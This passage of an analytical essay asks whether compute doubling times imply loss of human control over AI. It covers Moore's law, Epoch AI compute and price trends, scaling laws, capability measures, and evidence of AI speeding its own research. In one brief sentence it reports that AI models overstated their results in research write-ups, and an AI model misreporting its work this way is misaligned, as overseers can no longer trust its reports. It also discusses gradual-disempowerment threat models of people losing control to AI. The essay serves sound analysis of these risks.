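Chess engines are a harder test, because an engine's aim does conflict with its opponent's. The best engines beat every human player, and a grandmaster may not understand why a move is good until she has lost. But the engine can act only on the board, and the players can set up the pieces and start again. Hutter notes that IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, was perhaps the best chess player on Earth but could do nothing else. People would have far more reason to fear an equally strong chess program with authority to launch real missiles.

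These examples show that rapid improvement is not enough to cause loss of control, but they don't show that AI will stay as manageable as calculators. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that a person using a calculator still has to decide which sums are worth doing and what the answers mean, while AI can increasingly make those decisions too.

Their own scenario describes how people could lose control permanently without any sudden jump in capability and without AI systems that plot against them. Every system might do exactly what its owner asked.

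The scenario starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and about 60% of its output pays for labour. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. If it were funded by taxes on AI companies instead, it would have less reason to do so, much as some governments funded by oil revenue give little attention to their citizens.

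Competition would push institutions in this direction. A company that kept humans making its decisions would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that kept its army or civil service human might fall behind its rivals. People could ask the state to share out the wealth, but they would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such remedies often move the problem from one institution to another. People might lose the ability to change course even if they stayed rich for a long time.

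The first model can represent this without any improvement in machines. Suppose a city uses the same AI system for five years to decide who receives housing benefit, and each year halves the hours its staff spend checking the decisions. The ratio of capability to supervision grows 32-fold, although the system is no more capable than it was at the start. In the second model, the delay d may stay the same while the strength of correction k falls below a. People still notice the problem in time, but they can no longer do much about it.

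Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, perhaps before the most advanced AI arrives. In the second model, this means k may rise when people become alarmed. He thinks AI's spread could then branch, stall or reverse, and that the conflict over it could itself be highly disruptive.

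It is fair to object that the scenario seems too smooth, but Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance. They argue that it might fail because AI could help a state predict and suppress protest, and because companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics. Their argument shows that resistance could fail, but not that it would. Jedlička uses history to illustrate how societies respond to technology and doesn't claim that AI will follow any particular precedent. The least certain part of the scenario is whether the loss of control would be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that would help, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision.

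### What a doubling time can settle

A fixed doubling time is not sufficient for loss of control, as calculators and chess engines show. It isn't necessary either, because a machine that never improves can be too fast for its operator, people can give up control of a machine that improves slowly, and the doubling time would shrink in a software explosion. If the missing premises hold, a doubling time can help estimate how long people have to prepare.

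Whether the argument describes the real world then depends on four questions of fact:

1. Has computing power doubled on a steady schedule, and does it still?
2. How much more capable do machines become when they have more computing power?
3. Does human supervision fall behind as machines improve, even with the help that AI gives to supervisors?
4. Can laws and institutions adapt in time, or else slow the machines down and limit what they have the power to do?

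## Has computing power doubled on a fixed schedule?

Computing power has grown roughly exponentially for sixty years, but not on a fixed schedule. The doubling time has changed more than once, and current figures range from about five months to more than two years, depending on what is being measured. The shortest doubling times mostly reflect how quickly companies are increasing their spending.

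### How one year became two years, and then 18 months

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the chip and its package among them, but it also makes a defect more likely, and a defective chip is worthless. In 1965 the number that made each component cheapest was about 50. That number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore saw no reason for this to change for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975.

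By 1975, Moore was at Intel and had a different forecast. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), he attributed the roughly 65,000-fold growth in components per chip since 1959 to three causes. Chips had become 20 times larger, and finer lines had let manufacturers fit 32 times as many components into the same area. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "circuit and device cleverness", such as wasting less of the surface on gaps and wiring.

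The best chip designs left little space to save. Moore thought better design could contribute another factor of four at most, so he expected growth to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. As a rough check, his figures for larger chips and finer lines give a combined 640-fold gain, which is 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, his newer data also included more microprocessors, which were somewhat less dense than memory chips.

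Moore therefore changed the schedule only ten years after he proposed it. He asked what had caused the growth and whether each cause could continue, which is a better method than extending a line on a chart. Neither paper mentions 18 months. That figure was David House's estimate of how long chip performance would take to double, and it assumed that transistors would become faster as well as more numerous.

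### Why everything improved together until about 2005

Smaller transistors also switch faster and use less power. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, worked out the relationship in 1974, and engineers call it Dennard scaling. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches per second. Suppose a manufacturer shrinks every length to 70% of what it was and lowers the voltage to 70% as well. Each transistor then takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip. Its capacitance falls to 70% and it can switch about 1.4 times as often. Its power use is 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or about half of what it was. The chip has twice as many transistors and gives off no more heat.

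If all this takes two years, the chip can then do up to 2.8 times as much work, which is a doubling every 16 months, close to House's 18. Moore noticed part of the effect in 1965, when he wrote that smaller circuits could run faster on the same power per unit of area.

While Dennard scaling lasted, a single doubling time could reasonably describe "computers" because transistor count, speed, energy efficiency and cost all improved together. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* reports that the computing power of personal computers doubled every 1.5 years between 1975 and 2009. In 2001, the year of Hawking's interview, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that price-performance doubled every 1.6 years, or 19 months, according to Epoch AI's collection of earlier estimates. Hawking's figure was therefore a fair description of the recent past when he used it.

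Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s, when manufacturers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. A transistor is a switch that doesn't turn off completely at very low voltages, so it leaks current all the time. If the voltage stays the same, the power formula gives 0.7 × 1 × 1.43, or about 1. Each smaller, faster transistor then uses as much power as the old one. Because twice as many fit in the same area, the heat from each square millimetre would double with every generation and be 32 times as great after five.

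Chipmakers responded by giving up most of the increase in switching speed. Intel sold a 3.8-gigahertz desktop processor in 2004. If clock speeds had kept rising 1.4-fold every two years, desktop processors would run at about 170 gigahertz in 2026, but the fastest run at around 6.

Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip. Additional processors speed up only work that splits into parts they can do at the same time. AI splits up well because it consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and graphics processing units (GPUs), which contain thousands of small processors, do this very well.

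The later gains, however, came with higher power use and prices. Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues (2019) collected data on more than 4,000 processors and attributed the continuing rise in GPU performance partly to higher power limits. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied chips from Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips. They found that its best data-centre chip used 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025, and that the launch price of its best chips rose by about 23% a year.

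### Is Moore's law itself slowing?

Even the growth in transistor counts, which continued after Dennard scaling ended, now seems to be falling behind a doubling every two years. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the environmental effects of computing, has been building a database of processors with colleagues at MIT. *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) presented the first results in October. "Moore's law is definitely slowing," Koomey wrote, "and we have the data (through 2025) to prove it." His chart compares the average number of transistors on a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in an ordinary computer, with the number expected if it had doubled every two years since 1975. The post does not give a new doubling time.

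Thorstad's transistor counts for the best circuits of 1972 and 2022 seem to contradict this, because they imply 25 doublings in 50 years, exactly Moore's rate. But Koomey averaged each year's processors, while Thorstad chose the largest. Also, Thorstad's 2022 example is an Apple processor made of two pieces of silicon joined together. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe how Nvidia did the same in 2024 because its chips were close to the largest size that manufacturing equipment can print.

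Joining two chips doubles the number of transistors in the package without making any of them smaller. Moore originally asked about the cheapest way to make a component, and by that standard two joined chips are less impressive than one chip with twice the density. Koomey's result seems the better guide to the underlying technology, though it covers CPUs rather than the chips AI companies mainly buy.

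### Doubling times today

Most of the current figures for AI come from Epoch AI, which keeps the main ones up to date in *Trends in AI* (2026).

| What doubles | How it is counted | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips, with 16-bit numbers (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | Per chip | 2007–2025 | 1.3 years |
| Memory of the same chips (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | Per chip | 2007–2025 | 2.7 years |
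| Price-performance of 470 models of GPU (Epoch AI) | Per dollar | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years |
| Price-performance of the AI chips that companies bought (Epoch AI) | Per dollar | Since 2023 | 1.7 years |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter (Epoch AI) | In total | Since 2024 | 9 months |
| Computing power of the largest AI data centre (Epoch AI) | In total, at one site | Since August 2024 | 7 months |
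| Training compute of leading language models (Epoch AI) | Operations per model | Since 2020 | 5.2 months |

Even the speed of a chip has no single doubling time. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.4 years across Nvidia's whole range of data-centre chips. Rahman (2024) found that it doubled every 2.3 years across a wider range of AI chips. Over ten years, the first rate implies about 127-fold growth and the second about 20-fold.

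Much of the difference comes from tensor cores, circuits for the matrix multiplications used in AI, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues treat them as the next stage of the same trend, while Rahman treats them as an improvement on top of it. Including them makes sense when measuring how fast AI developers' chips have become. But a chipmaker can introduce tensor cores only once, so a trend that includes them is a less reliable guide to future growth than it appears.

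A similar problem arises when newer chips use shorter numbers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has spoken of a 25-fold improvement every five years, a doubling time of about 1.1 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that such estimates compare older chips using 16-bit numbers with newer ones using numbers as short as 4 bits. Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed, so going from 16 bits to 4 doubles it twice without better transistors. Only two more halvings are possible, because no number can be shorter than one bit.

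The two figures for price-performance also measure different things, so they don't show that the doubling time has fallen from 2.5 years to 1.7. The older figure counts all GPU models equally, including gaming ones, and uses 32-bit speed. The newer one covers only AI chips and gives more weight to those that companies spent more on. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, which cover the same Nvidia chips throughout, growth in speed per dollar works out to a doubling every 2.5 years for 32-bit numbers and every two years for 16-bit numbers.

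The newer series is also very uneven. Epoch AI found that the price-performance of newly bought AI chips rose by only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, a rate at which doubling would take 12 years. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up a fifth of spending at the end of 2024 and nearly four-fifths a year later. Epoch AI's estimated doubling time of 1.7 years, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 2.3 years, averages the slow period and the rapid rise that followed.

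A comparison over a longer period supports the average. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as powerful, so a dollar buys 37 times as much computing power. Over those nine years, computing power per dollar doubled about every 1.7 years. Price-performance may therefore be fairly predictable over a decade but hard to predict for the next year.

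### How much of the growth is spending

The last three rows of the table have much shorter doubling times than the others because a company can increase its total computing power by buying more chips. In Epoch AI's data, spending on AI chips rose 16-fold after inflation, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Computing power per dollar rose 2.5-fold over the same period. The computing power sold per quarter therefore grew about 40-fold, or 5.3 doublings, of which four came from higher spending and only 1.3 from more computing power per dollar.

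The same is true of training compute, which has grown fivefold a year while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold, so each dollar bought about 43% more computation every year. If developers stopped increasing their budgets and nothing else changed, training compute would double about every two years, as in Moore's law, instead of every five months.

A chip works equally well however its owner paid for it, so growth in computing power that comes from higher spending is just as real to a supervisor as any other growth, but it is harder to sustain. Another 16-fold rise would bring spending on AI chips to nearly $4 trillion a year, more than a tenth of the American economy. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were together on course to invest more in the third quarter of 2026 than their businesses brought in. They can borrow the difference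 for a while, but not at an ever-increasing rate.

Annual growth in the computing power of the chips sold each quarter slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold since 2024, according to Epoch AI. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

Another limit on training compute is the length of training runs. Developers have increased compute partly by training for longer, but a three-month run that doubled in length every year would last two years after three doublings. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out that the computing power behind the largest training runs can grow faster than the world's total only by taking a larger share of it, which can't continue indefinitely.

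### What happened to prices in 2026

Epoch AI's price-performance series stops at the end of 2025, so it doesn't cover the 2026 rise in the cost of renting AI chips. Many companies rent these chips by the hour, and rents normally fall as a chip ages. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026) reported that rents for Nvidia chips had risen by about 48% in the months leading up to April, even though supply had increased. An analyst it quoted blamed shortages of electricity, memory and chipmaking capacity.

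By October, rents for the B200, a Blackwell chip, had risen 120% since January, and those for the older H200 had risen 160%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year. Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius (NASDAQ* that the rental company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% on 1 October.

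After a 120% rise in the rental price, a dollar rents only 45% as much time on the same chip. For a company that rented B200s, that rise cancelled about two years of progress at the rate of one doubling every 1.7 years. The rental price of the H100, which the industry often uses as a benchmark, rose 35%, cancelling about nine months of progress.

These figures are rough because there is no single market price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Rents also reflect scarcity more than technology. A B200 did as much work in October as it had in January, and a company that already owned one lost nothing. The memory shortage probably also raised the cost of making new chips, but we can't tell from rents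 by how much.

Total computing power kept growing in 2026, even though each dollar spent on renting it bought less. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of Google's AI chips shipped by Broadcom, its manufacturing partner, doubled between the second and third quarters of that year. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful ones.

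### What past growth can say about the future

To test how far such trends can be trusted, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected the yearly costs of 53 improving technologies, including transistors and Japanese beer. They repeatedly picked a past date, forecast later costs using only data from the years before it, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They made more than 6,000 forecasts this way, for up to 20 years ahead.

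They treated progress as a random walk with drift, in which

log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + a random shock

Suppose a factory fire delays a new chip by a year. If progress followed a fixed schedule, engineers would make up the lost year. If progress is a random walk, they don't, and every later chip also arrives a year late. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average than a fixed schedule, especially for the near future. The technologies in their data had fairly consistent long-term trends, but did not return to a fixed schedule after a setback.

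Forecasts in this model get worse the further ahead they look. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error, measured in units of a typical yearly shock (squared), is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term reflects the accumulation of shocks. The forecaster also has to estimate the trend, which adds the τ²/m term because a small error in a line's slope produces a large error further along the line.

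Farmer and Lafond found that the cost of transistors fell by about 39% a year, with yearly changes typically departing from that trend by 0.24 on the logarithmic scale. A forecaster with 37 yearly changes to learn from would expect the cost to fall about 150-fold in the next ten years and would typically be wrong by a factor of 2.4 in either direction, so a 60-fold or 350-fold fall would not be very surprising. Over 25 years, the typical error is about fivefold. With only five yearly changes, it is more than sixfold after ten years. The true errors are probably somewhat larger, because good years tend to follow good years.

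This is a reason to be careful with the shortest doubling times, most of which rest on only two to six years of data. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster tend to fluctuate more. They mention longer-term studies of computing that found growth sped up, and suggest that a fixed doubling time may be a reasonable approximation only for 50 years or less.

Forecasters also have to decide whether to measure progress against time, as Moore's law does, or against total production, as Wright's law does. Under Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If that percentage is 20%, costs fall by 20% a year while total output doubles every year, but the same fall takes two years if output takes two years to double.

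Béla Nagy and colleagues compared Wright's law and Moore's law in 2013. In a passage quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), they concluded that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Farmer and Lafond call the result roughly a tie. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law forecasts too much progress, the other usually does too, by a similar amount. This is expected when production grows at a steady rate, because experience then also grows steadily over time.

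The choice between Wright's law and Moore's law matters more when production changes pace, as it has for AI chips. If Wright's law is right, the spending boom is making chips improve faster than they otherwise would, and a collapse in spending would slow both chip production and improvement. If Moore's law is right, chips would keep improving at the same rate through a slump. The historical data aren't enough to tell which law is right, and the truth may well lie in between.

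Moore's law has not depended on the passage of time alone, because chipmakers have had to put more and more research into keeping up with it. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to take more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. That is growth of about 7% a year for more than four decades. If effort had stayed at its old level and progress were proportional to it, a doubling would have come to take about 36 years instead of two. The industry also used Moore's law as a target when it planned its research, so the doubling was regular partly because companies expected it and paid for the research to achieve it.

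### Two old forecasts

Hawking's 18-month doubling implies 4,096-fold growth in speed and memory over 18 years, the period covered by Del Sozzo and colleagues' data (2007 to 2025). At the rates they found for Nvidia's best data-centre chips, speed with 16-bit numbers grew about 12,000-fold, three times as much as Hawking's figure implies, but memory grew only about 110-fold. Memory also limits how much of the speed is useful, because a chip that can't fetch numbers quickly enough has to wait for them. The speed at which these chips can fetch numbers has grown no faster than the size of their memory.

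Hawking's figure is less accurate for price-performance. Between 2006 and 2021, a doubling every 18 months would have meant 1,024-fold growth, but at the rate in Epoch AI's older series, growth was about 70-fold. From his interview in 2001 to 2026, a doubling every 18 months would have meant about 104,000-fold growth. No single series covers that whole period, but if price-performance doubled every 18 months until 2006, every 2.5 years until 2023 and every 1.7 years since then, it grew about 4,000-fold. This estimate leaves out the one-time gain from moving suitable work from CPUs to GPUs, which would have to be about 25-fold to close the gap.

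Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a bolder forecast in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an April 2000 essay in *Wired*. He expected that by 2030 people would be able to build, in quantity, machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. A millionfold gain in 30 years takes about 20 doublings, which is again one every 18 months.

A good personal computer in 2000 could do at most about 4 billion operations a second with 32-bit numbers. By 2025, a graphics card for about $2,000, roughly what such a computer had cost, could do about 100 trillion. That is a 25,000-fold gain. At Joy's rate, the gain would have been about 100,000-fold. But Nvidia's B300, a data-centre chip from the same year, can do 4,500 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers. That is slightly more than a million times the old computer's figure, five years before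 Joy's date.

The B300 costs tens of thousands of dollars, uses far more power than a computer did in 2000 and calculates with fewer digits, so the comparison makes Joy's prediction look more accurate than it was. It is still the more relevant comparison for the argument about control, because AI developers use data-centre chips and buy them by the hundred thousand. Joy expected the growth to come from molecular electronics, circuits built out of individual molecules. Most of it has come from silicon chips designed for one kind of arithmetic, and from customers willing to pay for larger chips.

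## How far does more computing power make machines more capable?

Extra computing power reliably makes AI systems better at predicting text, but each further improvement takes much more of it than the last. The systems have still become more capable quickly, because developers have spent far more on computing, found methods that need less of it and changed how they train the systems. Capability could therefore keep rising for some time even if chips stopped improving.

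### What a scaling law predicts

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text, a stage they call pretraining. The model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. When researchers plotted loss against training compute, they found a regular curve, which they call a scaling law:

L = E + a · C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants a and b depend on the data and the type of model. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and other researchers at OpenAI estimated b at about 0.05 for language models, treating E as zero.

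Such a small exponent makes progress expensive. With b at 0.05 and E at zero, a developer who wants to lower a loss of 3.0 in equal steps needs this much compute:

| Loss | Training compute (first model = 1) | Increase over the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1 | |
| 2.7 | 8 | 8-fold |
| 2.4 | 87 | 11-fold |
| 2.1 | 1,250 | 14-fold |

Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. If compute kept doubling every 5.2 months, as it has recently, that increase would take nearly nine years.

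The law predicts loss, and a small fall in loss can greatly change what a model can do. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively in steps. A model at about 0.76, less than a quarter below GPT-3.5, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

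Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more transformative abilities to appear as loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. So even a supervisor who could forecast the next model's loss exactly would not know which abilities to test for.

### Better methods and a second stage of training

Most of the recent growth in training compute came from larger budgets. Each year, developers also need less computation to get a given result. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimated this reduction using the cost of running AI models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) between April 2024 and November 2025. For the most cost-effective models, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

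Some of that fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of competition, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can run, so companies sell them at close to cost. They then divided the fall in price by the improvement in chips. That left a fall of about threefold a year, which they attribute to more efficient algorithms. At that rate, work that needs 900 chips today would need 100 of the same chips in two years.

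This estimate covers running models, not training them. If training became more efficient at the same rate, a fivefold yearly increase in training compute would have the effect of a fifteenfold one.

Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because these models are larger and generate much more text while working on a problem. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, roughly half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per test. Matching last year's performance quickly gets cheaper, but part of this year's improvement comes from developers spending more.

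The scaling law also leaves out a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. "Reasoning models", which work through a problem in writing before they answer, depend heavily on it. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect this stage at all (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). His article compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A Chinese report on it, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

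| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores below the reasoning models o1 and o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet predict text equally well, each with a loss of 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5.

Developers have used these methods to do more with smaller training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Continuing the earlier trend would have required about 10^27 operations. According to 凤凰网, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable of their time. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure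 in a single run. He adds that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

The second step of the five-step argument, that more computing power makes machines more capable, is therefore true but incomplete. A regulator who tracked only the size of training runs would have missed much of the progress of the past two years.

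### What the current measures count

*Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Over the same period, developers also used more reinforcement learning and let models compute for longer before answering, so the data can't show how much each change contributed. One of the four measures the paper examined, a coding test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on working under such limits.

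METR measures a model's task horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks, mostly in software, that the model completes 50% of the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's early-2026 update, estimates that it doubled about every 3.5 months for models released since 2024, or grew roughly tenfold a year.

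The latest of these horizons, 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, is very uncertain because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR's range runs from 5 to 66 hours. Going from GPT-5's three hours to 12 hours in six months means the horizon doubled every three months. At the low end of METR's range, it would have doubled every eight months, and at the high end, about every six weeks.

A long task horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do any job of that length. Benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to mark, while real projects depend on other people and often have unclear goals. In an experiment summarised in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data on work inside the company to show that the length of real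 tasks its AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's results implied. This is a serious objection to forecasts based on the task horizon, although four months at one company is a short record.

Falling prices may matter as much for supervision as either of these measures. If the price of a given quality of work falls 5- to 10-fold a year, a company with a fixed budget can buy twice as much of it every four or five months, and somebody has to check that work.

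### The same progress on different scales

Imagine an AI system that does a job in steps and fails if it gets any step wrong. Every year its developers halve the share of steps it gets wrong.

| Year | Steps done correctly | Longest job it finishes half the time | Doublings since the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 17 steps | 0 |
| 2 | 98% | 34 steps | 1 |
| 3 | 99% | 69 steps | 2 |
| 4 | 99.5% | 138 steps | 3 |

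All three columns describe the same four systems. Progress appears to slow when plotted as the share of correct steps, with gains shrinking from two percentage points to half a point. It appears exponential when plotted as the length of the job, and linear when plotted as the number of doublings.

The index and the task horizon differ in the same way. Before reasoning models, the index rose 6 points a year while the horizon doubled every seven months, or about 1.7 doublings a year. Since then, the figures have been 14 points and about 3.4 doublings. The periods don't match exactly, but in both, one doubling of the horizon corresponds to roughly four points on the index. The index's straight line and the horizon's exponential curve therefore probably reflect much the same progress.

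It is therefore a mistake to treat a doubling of one measure as a doubling of capability. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) note that the task horizon doubles every seven months, and infer that AI systems become over three times more capable each year and would be more than 1,000 times as capable within six years. A reader of the index could just as well claim that a system gaining 14 points on a score of 150 had become 9% more capable. Neither statement means much. The index has no natural zero, so a percentage gain on it is like saying that 20 degrees Celsius is twice as hot as 10. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130.

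A sudden acceleration is harder to dismiss as an effect of the chosen scale than a gradual one. Redrawing a graph on another smooth scale can straighten a gradual curve, but it can't remove a sharp bend or change the ratio of the slopes on either side of it. The index sped up by a factor of 2.3 and the horizon by a factor of 2, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the acceleration. The choice of tests still could, because both measures rely on tasks that a computer can mark, and reinforcement learning works best on those tasks. The agreement between the two measures is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

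Anyone who says that capability doubles should say what doubles and why a supervisor would notice. If AI systems produce eight hours' worth of work at a time instead of one hour's, a supervisor has more to read and more places to check for errors. She can't work out from a 12-point rise on an index how much longer her review will take.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, whose internal data METR worked with from August to October 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The figure was 1.9 on the benchmark index alone, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that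 faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the acceleration.

It credited about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). On that estimate, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate instead of twice. METR called the 80% very uncertain. It also warned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative to avoid helping competitors, so readers can't examine it.

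Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would fit a single jump in spring 2026, with the pace otherwise unchanged. The internal models that Anthropic showed METR don't fit that pattern.

Other figures from Anthropic are more striking but less informative. Employees estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered these estimates very weak evidence. Engineers produced eight times as much code as before, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

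Chan and colleagues report the company's estimate that the share of its research and development completed by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Even if AI did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research and development would go only 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require AI to speed up the other 74% too. This fits what staff told METR, that AI mostly assists researchers and rarely works alone.

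Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, a sevenfold acceleration. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power and less to automation, though AI did help design its most recent models.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of computing power to spare. Mowshowitz supports this explanation in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observing that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by an average of about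 0.04 a year, which makes the sevenfold bend look partly like catching up. The bend is good evidence of rapid progress, but weak evidence that AI caused it.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The following month, however, one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. The situation may have changed in a few weeks, or he may have been using the term more loosely than the October report did. The report deserves more weight because, unlike his remark, it gives measurements.

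Tests of particular research skills help to explain why the companies' results differ. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments and draw conclusions on eight research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt by a human expert. But when Epoch AI tested two models on inventing a training method, the better one achieved 15% of the human gain and the other only 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

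AI also does much better when easy improvements remain. Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make a piece of training code run faster. The speed-up they achieved rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged*.

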